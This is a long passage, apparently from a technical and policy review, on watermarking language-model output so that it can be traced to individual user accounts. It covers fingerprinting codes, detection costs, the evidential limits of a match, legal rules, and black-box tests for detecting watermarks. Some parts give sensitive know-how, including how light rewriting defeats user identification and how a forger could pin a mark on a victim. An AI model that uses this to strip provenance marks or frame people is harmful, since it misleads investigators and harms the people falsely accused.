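The proof requires a zero-bit watermark that almost never matches unmarked text and that survives whenever at least one block does. The watermark must also be undetectable, meaning that no one without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output with any realistic amount of computing, even after many prompts. This is a stronger property than preserving the average word probabilities. Cohen and colleagues count both green lists and Aaronson's rule among the methods that lack it. The tournament in SynthID-Text can preserve those averages, but that alone does not make it undetectable.

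Undetectability matters because the sampler has to scatter the digits at random. A customer who could tell which blocks use the same key could publish only those that carry the first digit. For watermarks that are not undetectable, Cohen and colleagues can prove only a much weaker guarantee, which requires the published text to contain nearly every block the customer ever received from the model. They suggest using several interchangeable keys for each digit to make the blocks harder to sort, though this slows detection in proportion to the number of keys. They also suspect, but do not prove, that a watermark without full undetectability may be good enough in practice.

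The watermark must also withstand users who adapt their prompts to earlier answers. Previous proofs covered only a single prompt, so they don't rule out a service that switches its watermark off whenever the prompt contains marked text. Every answer to an ordinary prompt would carry the mark, but a user could remove it by pasting the answer back in and asking for a new version. Cohen and colleagues prove that one earlier scheme, by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, meets all their conditions, but its guarantee covers only blocks that the user copies word for word.

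### Users who pool their texts

Plain account numbers do not protect against customers who work together. Suppose customers 11 (1011) and 2 (0010) each paste passages from their own account into one document. Their numbers differ in the first and fourth digits. If the document contains customer 11's block for the first digit and customer 2's block for the fourth, the detector reads 1010 and identifies customer 10, who had nothing to do with the document.

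Film distributors face the same problem when they send advance copies to reviewers. A distributor can make each copy unique by varying small details from scene to scene, but reviewers who cut their copies together can produce a version that matches none of them. Fingerprinting codes solve this by giving every copy a much longer codeword. Wherever the colluders' codewords agree, the mixture must agree with them. The code has enough digits that any mixture is recognisably close to at least one colluder's codeword and not to anyone else's. The provider compares the digits it recovers with each customer's codeword and accuses the customers whose codewords are close enough.

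Cohen and colleagues replace the account numbers with such codewords. If no more than a chosen number of users collude, the detector identifies at least one of them and has only a negligible probability of identifying an innocent user. It cannot guarantee identifying all of them, because the group could publish text from only one account.

The codewords are long. *ZK-Trace* (2026) gives the length of the standard code, by Gábor Tardos, as growing with c² log(N/ε), where c is the number of colluders, N the number of users and ε the accepted chance of a false accusation. Doubling the number of colluders therefore quadruples the length, while going from a million users to a billion adds about a quarter when ε is one in a million. With Tardos's original constant of 100 and the same ε, protection against two colluders among a million users takes about 11,000 digits instead of the 20 needed without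 it. Later refinements have shortened these codes.

Some digits will have no surviving block, so Cohen and colleagues use a version of the code that tolerates blanks. Its codewords are even longer, but the detector no longer needs the last few missing digits, which reduces the total text needed when the guarantees are strict. The number of blocks needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of users and somewhat faster than the square of the number of colluders.

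### Does the guarantee hold at practical lengths?

Even without colluders, some digits come up repeatedly before others appear at all, because the sampler chooses the digit for each block at random. Reading all L digits with a chance of failure of at most e^(−λ) takes about L(ln L + λ) blocks. Here λ (lambda) is a security setting, and higher values make every kind of failure less likely.

The scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir guarantees detection of a block of ℓ tokens only if the block contains at least (8/ln 2)λ√ℓ bits of entropy. Li and colleagues measured about 3.4 bits per token in text from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. At that rate, with λ = 20 (failure rates of roughly one in a million or less), a block must be about 4,700 tokens long. Reading a 20-digit account number takes 460 blocks, or more than 2 million tokens.

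The proof applies only at these lengths. The watermark may well work on shorter texts, but the proof does not guarantee that it can be traced to a user, or even detected, in a 500-word essay.

A looser estimate uses the 300-token blocks from the green-list example and accepts a 5% chance of leaving a digit blank. A 20-digit number then takes about 120 blocks, which is 36,000 tokens or 27,000 English words. This only indicates the scale, because green lists do not meet the conditions of the proof. One key per user needs 456 tokens for the same million accounts. The block method needs more text because each block must be recognisable by itself and reveals only one digit.

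Protection against collusion is even less feasible. Even if the detector had to read only half of the 11,000 digits in the two-colluder example, at one 300-token block per digit, it would need more than 1.6 million tokens.

However, the blocks can come from several documents. Cohen and colleagues consider a bot that runs romance scams through one account and writes to its victims for months. Investigators who collected 27,000 words of its messages could run them through the detector together, and a single message of a few hundred words might be enough to show that a model wrote it.

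## How much computing does the search for a user take?

To test a text for a shared watermark, the detector computes a score for each token from the key and the preceding tokens. Each of these computations is one keyed evaluation, so a 500-token text takes 500. A tournament with 30 rounds also takes 500, because a single hash output has enough bits for all 30 of a token's scores.

With one key per user, the detector repeats the calculation for every candidate. A 500-token text and a billion users take 500 billion evaluations.

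The search time depends on how the software performs each evaluation. *CATMark* (2025) timed a standard green-list detector at 0.836 seconds on texts of about 560 tokens. That is slow for 560 small calculations, probably because the usual software shuffles the entire vocabulary at every token to find the colour of one word. At that speed, testing a billion keys one after another would take 26 years.

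### The cyclic-shift method

Fernandez and colleagues found a way to avoid generating a separate set of random numbers for each user. At each token, the seed produces a single long row of random numbers. The first user takes the row as it is, the second shifts it by one place, the third by two places, and so on. With five words and three users, one row might give these values:

| | overcast | grey | wet | mild | dry |
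|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (no shift) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ben (one place) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Carla (two places) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the text contains "grey", the three users' values are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, which are consecutive in the original row, starting at the place for "grey". The detector therefore shifts the row to that place, converts the values to scores and adds each score to that user's running total. After the last token, the totals are the users' final scores. If there are more users than words in the vocabulary, the scheme uses a longer row.

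For 1,000 users and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a separate row for each user would require 32 million random numbers per token of text, while the cyclic shift requires 32,000. For a billion users, the shift reduces the number needed from 32 trillion to a billion.

Most of this saving comes from not generating values that the detector never uses. To score "grey" with Ben's key, the detector needs only Ben's value for "grey", and a suitable hash function can compute that value alone. With a billion users, one key per user then takes a billion values per token, the same as the cyclic shift. The cyclic shift is still faster by a constant factor, because the detector hashes the preceding tokens once instead of once per user and reads the values from memory in order. With either method, the detector still has to update a billion scores at every token.

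### Decoders that read the account number directly

Position allocation, in which each token votes on one digit, needs no search. The detector evaluates each token once and counts the votes. Doubling the number of accounts adds one digit to the tally but doesn't change the number of evaluations.

Other designs fall between these extremes. The segment method of Qu and colleagues tries every value of one segment at each token, so a 32-bit number split into four eight-bit segments takes 256 evaluations per token. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* uses two keys per binary digit, or 60 keys for a billion users. Its fingerprinting version, which protects against users who pool their texts, must compare the recovered digits with every user's codeword, but testing whether a text is AI-written still requires only the digit keys.

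| Detector | Keyed evaluations for 500 tokens and a billion users |
|---|---|
| Shared mark | 500 |
| Position allocation | 500 |
| Two keys per digit, one pass over the text | 30,000 |
| Segments of eight bits | 128,000 |
| One key per user | 500 billion |

### Measured times

Qu and colleagues timed five designs on a server with 80 Intel Xeon processors at 2.1 GHz and four Nvidia V100 graphics cards. The table gives the seconds needed to extract one account number from a text of up to 200 tokens. The two largest figures are estimates.

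| Design | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift | 0.34 | 5.04 | 110 | 29,000 |
| Whole number in the seed (Message-Hash) | 0.58 | 3.14 | 35.5 | 8,300 |
| Segments with error correction | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Two keys per digit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Position allocation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The cyclic-shift search at 24 bits compared 16.8 million candidates over 200 tokens. It computed 3.4 billion scores in 110 seconds, or about 30 million per second. At that speed, searching a billion users over 500 tokens, which requires 500 billion scores, would take about 4.6 hours. Splitting the users among 100 such servers would cut the time to under three minutes.

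Better software makes the search much faster. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, a cyclic-shift detector took 7.8 milliseconds to compare a 350-token text with 65,536 candidates, a rate of about 2.9 billion scores per second. If that speed held for much longer lists of candidates, one machine would compute 500 billion scores in about three minutes.

Absolute times are therefore a poor guide to the designs themselves. *XMark* reports 8.45 seconds for the segment method with 8-bit numbers, but Gloaguen and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds for the same method with 16-bit numbers. They also found position allocation about 60 times slower than the cyclic shift at 16 bits, although position allocation needs far fewer evaluations. The growth in computing with the number of users is more informative, because tuning does not remove it.

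Direct decoders can be fast enough to screen text in bulk. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* reports decoding times of 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per text. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) timed its decoder on about 400,000 tokens and found that the time per token fell when the decoder processed more texts at once.

### A cheaper search through every account

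In the codebook design of Janas and colleagues, the detector still compares the text with every account, but each comparison takes much less computing. All users share one key, so the detector evaluates each token only once. It then compares the resulting string of 127 or 200 bits with each account's stored codeword, and a processor can compare 64 or more bits in one instruction. If each user had a separate key, the detector would have to evaluate every token again for each user.

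Searching 16.8 million codewords on an AMD Epyc 7302 processor took 4.1 milliseconds for 127-bit codewords and 13.3 milliseconds for 200-bit codewords. This search compares strings position by position, so a single inserted or deleted word misaligns everything after it. A search that allows for insertions and deletions took 75.5 milliseconds for 200-bit codewords on an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card.

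Timings by Janas and colleagues suggest that searching 32-bit numbers is feasible, although they regard it as too computationally demanding. The list would be 256 times as long as the one they timed, so searching it should take 256 times as long, or about 3 seconds for the simple comparison of 200 bits and 19 seconds for the more tolerant one. Memory is the bigger obstacle, since a codebook of 127-bit codewords grows from 256 megabytes to 64 gigabytes, twice what the graphics card holds. A provider could split the codebook across several cards or recompute the codewords from the key.

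They also tested a standard error-correcting code that needs neither a codebook nor a search. It took 2.3 milliseconds but lost accuracy on chat models. With Mistral 7B Instruct, it recovered 64.5% of 24-bit numbers from 127 tokens, compared with 96.3% for the codebook with the simple comparison.

### Shortening the list of candidates

Suppose a provider screens a million 500-token texts a day against a billion user keys. Even if each machine computes 2.9 billion scores per second, this would occupy about 2,000 machines around the clock. If the texts carry a separate shared mark, the detector can test for that first, at 500 scores per text, and search for a user only when it finds the mark. If a tenth of the texts are marked, about 200 machines are enough. Fu and Russell's published algorithm scores the shared mark and all the users in the same pass, so a provider would have to separate the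 two steps to get this saving.

If a text passes the initial test for the shared mark, the detector still compares it with a billion keys, so the initial test does not reduce the number of comparisons to correct for in the statistics.

Narrowing the candidates by date or model reduces both the computing and the number of comparisons. Suppose the text appeared a month after the release of the only model that could have written it, and 10 million accounts used that model during that month. The search falls from 500 billion evaluations to 5 billion, which takes less than three minutes even at the slower speed. The per-user false match rate can rise from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ and still give a global rate of one in a million, so the text needed in the green-list example falls from 558 tokens to 490.

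The shorter list is valid only if the provider chooses it without looking at the users' scores. If the provider finds nobody among the March users and then searches February's, it has to count both groups. The list must also include the real source. A publication date shows only the latest time the model could have written the text, and a user may have kept it for months before publishing it.

The watermark itself can supply the date. *TimeMark* (2026) proposes a mark that carries the time of generation. More simply, a provider could change the shared key every month. Covering two years would take 24 keys and 12,000 evaluations, and the matching key would give the month. If the identity mark is carried by different tokens from the shared-key mark, finding the month does not bias any user's score, so the provider can count only that month's users in the correction.

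If the provider draws its shortlist from the identity mark itself, such as the 16 account numbers that Yoo and colleagues' decoder can return, the statistical correction must still cover every account that could have made the list. Accounts make this list by matching the text, so an innocent customer who matches by chance is more likely than others to be on it. The provider can correct for only 16 comparisons if it tests those accounts on tokens that were not used to choose them, but this leaves less text for the test.

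### The cost while the model writes

The search runs only when someone investigates a text, but any slowdown during generation affects every request from every customer. Using one key per user has an advantage during generation because the sampler looks up or derives the key once per request, then does the same work per token as with a shared key. Anthropic says Claude's watermark has a negligible effect on speed, and giving each account its own key would not change that.

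The cyclic shift can be slower because the sampler may generate the full row at each token. Yoo and colleagues found that generation time rose from 14 to 50 seconds per text when the account number grew from 16 to 24 bits. A random number generator that can start anywhere in the row avoids this, because the sampler uses only the current user's stretch.

Multi-bit watermarks differ widely in how much they slow text generation. Gloaguen and colleagues generated 350-token answers to 64 questions with an 8-billion-parameter model, which produced 3,822 tokens per second without a watermark. The segment method made generation 1.6 times slower, position allocation and the cyclic shift 2.1 times, and ArcMark 19.5 times. Gloaguen and colleagues' own multi-bit version of SynthID-Text, which needs about 100 tournament layers, made it 24 times slower. These factors would be smaller for a larger model,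 which spends more time computing each token's probabilities. In the *XMark* tests, where running the model took most of the time, every method took around 11.5 seconds per text.

Putting more information into each token also slows generation. With *WorldCup*, generating a token took 0.08 seconds when it carried one bit and 0.69 seconds when it carried eight. The extra time was largely wasted, because accuracy was usually best at two bits.

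### Storing and replacing keys

A billion separate 256-bit keys would take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Deriving them from a master key saves this space, but anyone who steals it can compute every user's key, so a provider may want to replace the master key regularly.

Each replacement gives every user another key that might match an old text. If keys change monthly for two years and the text's date is unknown, the detector has to test 24 keys per user. For a billion users and 500 tokens, that makes 12 trillion evaluations, or about four and a half days at 30 million per second. Making 24 times as many comparisons also increases the text needed from 558 tokens to about 605. If the month is known, the detector tests only one key per user and needs neither the extra computing nor the extra text.

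The provider must keep old keys for as long as it wants to trace old texts. If it deletes a key and the master key it came from, it can no longer use the watermark to trace texts written with that key. A provider could delete old keys this way on a fixed schedule to protect its customers' privacy, which would also shorten the search.

### Which limit is tightest

Computing is the least limiting of the three constraints for a single investigation. A provider with a billion users can run even the least efficient search in hours, and more machines or better software shorten it to minutes. The one-key-per-user design becomes impractical mainly when a provider screens large volumes of text without first testing for a shared mark.

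Identifying one of a billion users in the green-list example takes 558 tokens, so a 500-token text is too short no matter how many machines run the search. More than half of those tokens are needed because searching a billion users requires a stricter threshold to limit false positives. Allowing a hundred times as many false positives would save only about 70 tokens, so text length is the tightest limit for most individual texts.

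## What would a match prove, and what would it add to the provider's logs?

Suppose a service gives every account its own key, and its detector matches an anonymous post to Ben's. The match is evidence about a text and a key. To hold Ben responsible for the post, an investigator has to establish four things:

- the post carries a real mark and does not just resemble one by chance
- the mark comes from Ben's account
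- Ben was the person using the account
- Ben is responsible for the passage in question

If each user has their own key, a strict threshold makes a chance match or a match to the wrong account unlikely. But a match can't show who was using the account or whose ideas the post contains.

### From an account to a responsible person

Even a genuine watermark can lead to the wrong account. A decoder may misread one digit of an account number, users who mix their texts can produce someone else's number, and the provider's table of keys and accounts may contain a mistake.

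A match also wouldn't show who used the account, since families and colleagues share logins and thieves steal passwords. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude reaches the model through its own developer account, so an account-level mark would identify the company for every answer the chatbot gave to a customer. Investigators would also need the company's records to find the customer.

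The last difficulty is that a match does not show what the model did with the text. Anthropic warns that a detected mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text, because people also use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise other people's work. Suppose Carla writes a pamphlet in Portuguese and Ben has Claude translate it into English. Claude chooses nearly every English word, so the translation carries a strong mark from Ben's account, although none of the ideas are Ben's. Light proofreading leaves a much weaker mark.

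United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* calls this the difference between "processed by" and "authored by". It adds that teachers, employers and courts may act on a detection result without reading Anthropic's warnings.

A match on a whole document also doesn't show which parts came from the user's account. Suppose a document has 1,500 tokens, 700 from Ben's account and 800 from someone who wrote without a model. If 70% of the marked tokens and half of the others are green under Ben's key, the detector counts 890 green tokens, compared with 750 expected by chance. The z-score is 7.2, just enough to single out Ben among a million users, but the other person could have written all of a threatening paragraph in the same document.

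The provider can test that paragraph separately. If it has only 150 tokens, it is too short for a search through a million accounts, but the rest of the document has already pointed to Ben, so the detector needs to try only his key. With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it would recognise about 97% of such paragraphs from Ben's account. A failed test would be weaker evidence that the paragraph came from elsewhere, since editing or predictable wording could have weakened the mark.

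### Scanning an archive or checking one suspect

If a provider scans 100 million unmarked texts at a global false positive rate of one in a million, it gets about 100 false matches, each naming a customer whose account had nothing to do with the text. How much the provider can trust a match depends on how many marked texts are in the archive it scans. The table assumes that the detector names the right user for 95% of the marked texts.

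| Marked texts among the 100 million unmarked ones | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 100 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 million | 950,000 | 100 | 99.99% |

Marked texts would be rare in an archive that is mostly older than the model, or in one where few people used that provider's service. In such an archive, two thirds of the accusations could be wrong even if the detector met its stated error rate exactly. Within a large archive, the share of correct matches may also be far lower among death threats than overall if models write very few of them.

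Suppose instead that the police already suspect Ben because of a payment record, and the provider tries only Ben's key, again with a one in a million chance of a false match. If a text from Ben's account has a 95% chance of matching, a match is 950,000 times as likely if the text came from his account as if it didn't. If the police had put the chance that it came from his account at one in ten, a match would raise the odds to more than 100,000 to 1. Testing only Ben's key also takes about half as much text as searching through a million accounts.

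This calculation works only if the suspicion did not come from the watermark. If a scan picked out Ben, repeating the test on the same text adds no new evidence.

The odds are also about Ben's account rather than Ben himself. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody else used the account to produce the text or forged its mark. A match is then only about 950 times as likely if Ben was involved as if he was not, and the odds after the test are about 105 to 1, down from over 100,000 to 1. A stricter threshold would not raise them, because misuse and forgery are a thousand times as likely as a chance match.

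### Editing hides the user before it hides the watermark

Rewriting a text weakens its mark. Identifying one of many users requires a higher score than detecting a shared mark, so it becomes impossible after less rewriting. The next table applies the green-list formula to a 500-token text in which 70% of the tokens were green before rewriting. The context width is four, and the global false positive rate is one in a million.

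| Share of words replaced | Detected with one key | Named among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | 98% |
| 5% | 98% | 45% |
| 10% | 70% | 4% |
| 20% | Under 5% | Almost none |

The column for one key applies both to detecting a shared mark and to checking a single suspect. So after someone replaces a tenth of the words, a provider could still confirm an existing suspicion in most cases but could hardly ever find the user by searching.

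These figures are calculated, and published tests seldom measure detection and naming on the same edited texts. The results from 2025 and 2026 fit the pattern, although they come from different texts and thresholds. OpenAI's detector still caught 17% of passages after a quarter of the words had changed. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, a change of only 10% left almost no 32-bit account numbers readable.

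Very light editing does less harm. Fu and Russell found that adding or deleting a few tokens barely changes the scores, but they used lenient thresholds. If a text has just enough evidence to single out one customer in a million, losing any of it would leave too little to do so.

### Forgery matters more when a mark names someone

People can also forge marks, and United Nations University cites research in which outsiders put a convincing one on human-written text. Forging a shared mark is often unnecessary, since anyone can get marked text by asking the model for it, but it can still do harm, for example by making a student's own essay look machine-written.

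A forger can use an identity mark to blame a specific person. Asking the model for marked text is enough to forge a shared mark, but here that text would carry the forger's own mark. The forger has to get into the victim's account or imitate the victim's mark. Imitating it is probably harder than imitating a shared mark, since each key appears in much less text, but the forger has more to gain. For example, someone who wanted to discredit a journalist could tie the journalist's account to a fabricated document.

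The victim would then face a very small p-value that looks as convincing as one from a real mark. It does not apply to the case, because it is calculated on the assumption that the writer did not know the key. A forger breaks that assumption by learning something about the key or by copying passages that carry the mark.

Providers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) agree to test their marks against copying, removal and tampering, including changes that misrepresent where a text came from. A provider with identity marks would have to test whether one user can produce another user's mark, a question that doesn't arise with a shared key.

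### The case for tracing

Fu and Russell argue that identity marks could replace more intrusive controls, as long as the provider tells its customers about the marks. To find spammers today, a provider may have to monitor all its customers' requests. With identity marks, it could wait until spam appeared, test it and close the account behind it, without looking at anybody else's requests.

Tracing should work best against people who publish a lot, since investigators can test their messages together if they have other reasons to think that one sender wrote them all. A mistake also does less harm than in a criminal case, because the provider can reopen an account, so it could accept weaker evidence than a court should. But a careful spammer could rewrite the messages or switch to a model with no watermark, so tracing would mostly catch careless spammers.

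### The case against tracing

The main objection is that the mark stays in the text after its first legitimate use. Fu and Russell themselves give the example of someone who has a language model rephrase a text to stay anonymous. A whistleblower might do this so that colleagues don't recognise their style. An identity mark would defeat the purpose, because it would link the rephrased text to the whistleblower's account.

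*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) develops this objection with a hypothetical case in which a provider gives an authority access to its detector and table of keys for one investigation. If the authority keeps that access and the keys stay the same, it can attribute every later text it finds to the same accounts. It could follow a person's writing for years without asking the provider again.

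An observer can do harm without knowing any names, because two texts that match the same key came from the same account. If a blogger publishes one article under their own name and another anonymously, a match could reveal who wrote the anonymous one, even if nobody opens the provider's customer records. With some watermarks, outsiders without a key may also learn to recognise an account's texts.

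To show that a zero-bit watermark is enough to attribute outputs to users, Aremu and colleagues gave separate keys to up to 16 simulated users and tested nine methods for text and three for images. For every method, someone who held the detectors and the table of keys could attribute at least 96% of the outputs to the right user. The test had very few users and a false positive rate of 1% for each key, so it does not show that surveillance of a whole population would be reliable. The researchers also found no actual misuse.

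Aremu and colleagues accept that an authorised search for a stated purpose is a proper use of a watermark, but they propose limits on how finely keys separate users, how long keys last and who may use the detector. For example, if a provider with a billion accounts gave one key to each group of 10,000, a match would narrow the search to 10,000 accounts, and investigators would need other evidence to narrow it further. Replacing keys regularly makes it harder to link old and new texts, but only for observers who can't see which keys belonged to the same account. They have not tested any of these limits.

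### What a mark adds to the logs

One reply to the critics is that providers already log requests. A provider that has stored its model's answers can search them for a suspicious passage. A long word-for-word match is better evidence than a watermark score, because the record can also show when the model wrote the passage and which login requested it. If the provider has kept the prompt, it can see whether Ben asked for a threatening letter or for a translation of one.

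Aremu and colleagues argue that the mark remains in the text after it leaves the provider, while the logs do not leave. Anyone with the detector and the table of keys can therefore trace a text without access to the stored conversations. This is a strong argument when outside parties need to do the tracing. An identity mark adds much less for a provider that keeps complete logs. It would mainly be another way to find the right record, and a text search that tolerates a few changed words might do that just as well.

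A match adds more when the provider deletes its logs. Suppose the provider erases conversations after 30 days but keeps each account's key. It could no longer look up what a customer generated, but it could still test text that turns up years later against that customer's key. A customer who relied on the 30-day limit would be traceable for much longer than they expected.

Deleting the logs also removes the best protection for someone the detector wrongly names. If complete records of Ben's account don't contain the passage or anything like it, the match is probably a coincidence or a forgery. Without those records, Ben has little evidence to dispute the score. A provider that used identity marks as evidence would therefore have a reason to keep more data about its customers, which weakens the claim that tracing is the less intrusive option.

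The EU Code makes logging optional and does not require providers to keep prompts. If a provider logs text to recognise it later, the log may contain only the model's output, and users must have control over what it stores and for how long. Such a log could confirm that a passage came from Ben's account, but it could not show whether Claude had drafted or proofread it.

### The EU Code

The AI Act's marking duty does not require any information about the user. The Code, which the European Commission has confirmed as an adequate way to show compliance, covers free-form text of more than 200 tokens and neither requires nor forbids identity marks. A shared mark is enough to comply, and in the green-list example 200 tokens would be too few to identify one user among a million.

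Sub-measure 2.1.2 normally requires providers to offer detection to the public if the public may see the content. For watermarks in free-form text, providers may limit access to verified experts while the technique is still unreliable. These experts include law enforcement, regulators, journalists and researchers, who can use the detector for free with no limit on requests.

Sub-measure 2.1.3 allows the provider to process a submitted text only to look for marks, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and requires the provider to delete the text immediately afterwards. Detection must also comply with EU privacy law. These rules limit what the provider learns from the person checking a text, but they do not directly address what that person may learn about the user who generated it.

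Another clause, in Measure 2.3, could make identity marks riskier. If a watermark contains additional information, the provider has to include it in the detection result. Read literally, this would apply to an account number in a multi-bit mark, so a newspaper or police force that checked a text might receive the number, although data protection law could prevent that. The clause applies less clearly when each user has a separate key, because the mark then contains no message and only the provider's table links the key to the account.

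While the Code was still a draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked that metadata, the information attached to a file, contain no personal information by default. It also wanted the Code to separate facts about the AI system, which providers should have to disclose, from data that can be traced to a person. The final Code partly meets these requests for metadata. It encourages providers to record the system, the company and the time, and to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. But plain text cannot carry metadata, so this wording does not settle what a text watermark may contain.

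### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention watermarks, so it neither forbids nor specifically permits identity marks. It covers personal data in any form, including text, and its definition of personal data includes identification numbers that can be linked to a living person, even if the link requires a separate table. A mark tied to an individual's account would very probably be personal data for a provider that holds the table.

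The provider would then need a legal basis for adding the mark and would have to tell users about it. It could not freely reuse the mark for unrelated purposes or keep the keys longer than necessary. Catching spammers might be a sufficient reason, but the provider would have to show that a less intrusive method would not work. A mark that identifies only a company would mostly fall outside the GDPR, which protects people, not organisations.

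It is less clear whether the mark is also personal data for a stranger who has the text but neither the key nor the table. Similarly, WITNESS calls the definition of personal data "genuinely contested" for signed metadata, and considers the GDPR alone insufficient for that reason.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to a direct rule on identity marks, but its marking and checking duties apply to images, video and audio, not to text. The original version prohibited a provider's detection tool from revealing "personal provenance data". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), this term covered personal information and any unique information about a device or service that could reasonably lead to a particular user. An account number in an image would clearly have qualified.

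A new law, SB 1000, replaced that rule on 30 September 2026. The checking tool may now reveal personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed after receiving a specific notice, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The provider also may not use or keep personal information from the content it checks beyond what the Act strictly requires.

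Both versions restrict what a checking tool reveals and what a provider may do with the data. Neither prohibits a hidden mark that the provider could link to an account. The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) requires a "unique identifier" in the hidden marks on images, video and audio. The identifier could be a random number for each file, but the law does not require it to be unconnected to the user.

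California's Act does not address identity marks in text, while the EU Code leaves the question open and the GDPR would allow them under certain conditions. Aremu and colleagues want providers to disclose how finely their keys separate users, how long the keys last and who can use the detector. The Code requires none of this. The GDPR would require a provider to tell users about a mark tied to their accounts, but a user who received no notice would have no simple way to check that the mark was absent.

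## How can outsiders detect a watermark without the secret key?

Outsiders can look for a watermark by sending a service many nearly identical requests and checking whether its word choices depend on the preceding words in a way that the model's normal behavior can't explain.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". The chance of "grey" rises to 75% in a one-round tournament if the key gives "grey" a score of 1 and "overcast" a score of 0. A single text contains only one such choice, and either word looks normal. But the key and the preceding words are the same in every fresh request, so "grey" gets the higher score each time and appears in about 75 of 100 answers. After different preceding words, the same key might give "overcast" the higher score. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes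 this effect as a loss of diversity, because responses that look ordinary individually are more alike under one key than they would otherwise be.

Even watermarking methods that preserve the model's probabilities can skew word choice under a single key, because they preserve those probabilities only on average over all possible keys. But if a model chooses "grey" 75% of the time, that alone doesn't prove there is a watermark, since the model might prefer that word anyway. An outsider has to separate the watermark from such preferences without an unmarked copy of the model for comparison.

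### A test for green lists

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents separate tests for three families of watermark. The tester sees only the text of the answers, not the model's probabilities, and cannot change the temperature.

For green lists, the prompt asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The model repeats the sentence in its answer, so the tokens just before the fruit are all digits. If the run of digits is at least as long as the context width, the seed depends on the digits and not on the opening words. Suppose the answers contain "plums" this often:

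| | 3333 | 5555 | 7777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I bought | 42% | 15% | 71% |
| I ate | 35% | 11% | 66% |
| I chose | 50% | 18% | 75% |

The digits make a large difference, in the same direction in every row, even though an ordinary model has little reason to avoid plums after a string of fives. The openings make a small difference, as they would in any model.

The full test combines ten openings with nine digits and samples each of the 90 combinations 100 times, which takes 9,000 requests. Its null hypothesis is that the digits do not affect the choice of fruit. The tester takes the fruit the model picks most often, converts its share of the answers for each combination to log-odds, and subtracts the median for that opening. Results more than 1.96 estimated standard deviations above zero are flagged as high, and those equally far below zero as low. For each digit, the tester counts the high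 flags and the low flags and keeps the larger count. The test statistic is the difference between the largest and smallest of these counts. If all ten openings have a low flag for 5555 and none has a flag for 3333, the statistic is ten, the maximum.

To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the 90 cells 10,000 times and counts how often a shuffled grid scores at least as high as the original. Random variation also produces flags, but they rarely line up under one digit.

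### A test for repeated responses

Some watermarks take their random numbers from a secret list instead of using the preceding words as a seed. The sampler works through the list, starting at a random place for each response. The same prompt and starting place always produce the same text, so a list of 256 numbers allows at most 256 different responses to a prompt.

The tester sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and compares the first 50 tokens of the responses. The null hypothesis is that they are all different. With a list of n numbers, the expected count of different responses among N is

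n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^N),

which gives about 251 for a list of 256 numbers and 791 for a list of 2,048. A Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, then shows whether the count of different responses grows more slowly than the count of requests.

Aaronson's rule can leave both kinds of trace. It uses the preceding words, and with one fixed key and no other randomness, it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

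### A test for watermarks that remember earlier requests

Other watermarks keep a record, or cache, of the contexts they have already used and switch off when one recurs, even in a later request. To detect the cache, the tester asks the model to write a long random string and then pick one of two fruits.

The tester first repeats this request with the same string. After the first answer, the context is in the cache, so the next 75 answers show the model's unmarked preference. The tester then collects 75 more answers, making sure the cache is empty before each one, for example by waiting or switching accounts. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one under the null hypothesis that each fruit has the same probability in both phases.

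This test does not apply to the published version of SynthID-Text, which remembers contexts only within a response.

### What the three tests found

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At a 5% significance threshold, the repeated-response test detected the type of watermark it targets in every run. The green-list test had a median p-value below the threshold for 54 of the 56 combinations of model and watermark settings, and both exceptions were on Qwen2-7B. The cache test always detected the strongest of its target watermarks but detected the weaker ones in 56% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. No test flagged an unmarked model in more than 10% of runs.

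Simple attempts to hide a green-list watermark did not work. The test still detected it when the sampler chose among three keys at random and when the provider switched the watermark off for every second request.

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues also tested three commercial services. The costs in the table assume OpenAI's GPT-4o prices from November of that year, and the last three columns give p-values.

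| Test | Requests | Cost | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 9,000 (8,100 in the cost estimate) | $2.43 | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Repeated responses | 1,000 | $0.28 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache | 150 | $0.10 | 0.51 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

None of the nine results is close to significant. The providers had not said that these services used a text watermark, so it was not known whether there was one to detect.

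### Water-Probe: one test for several families

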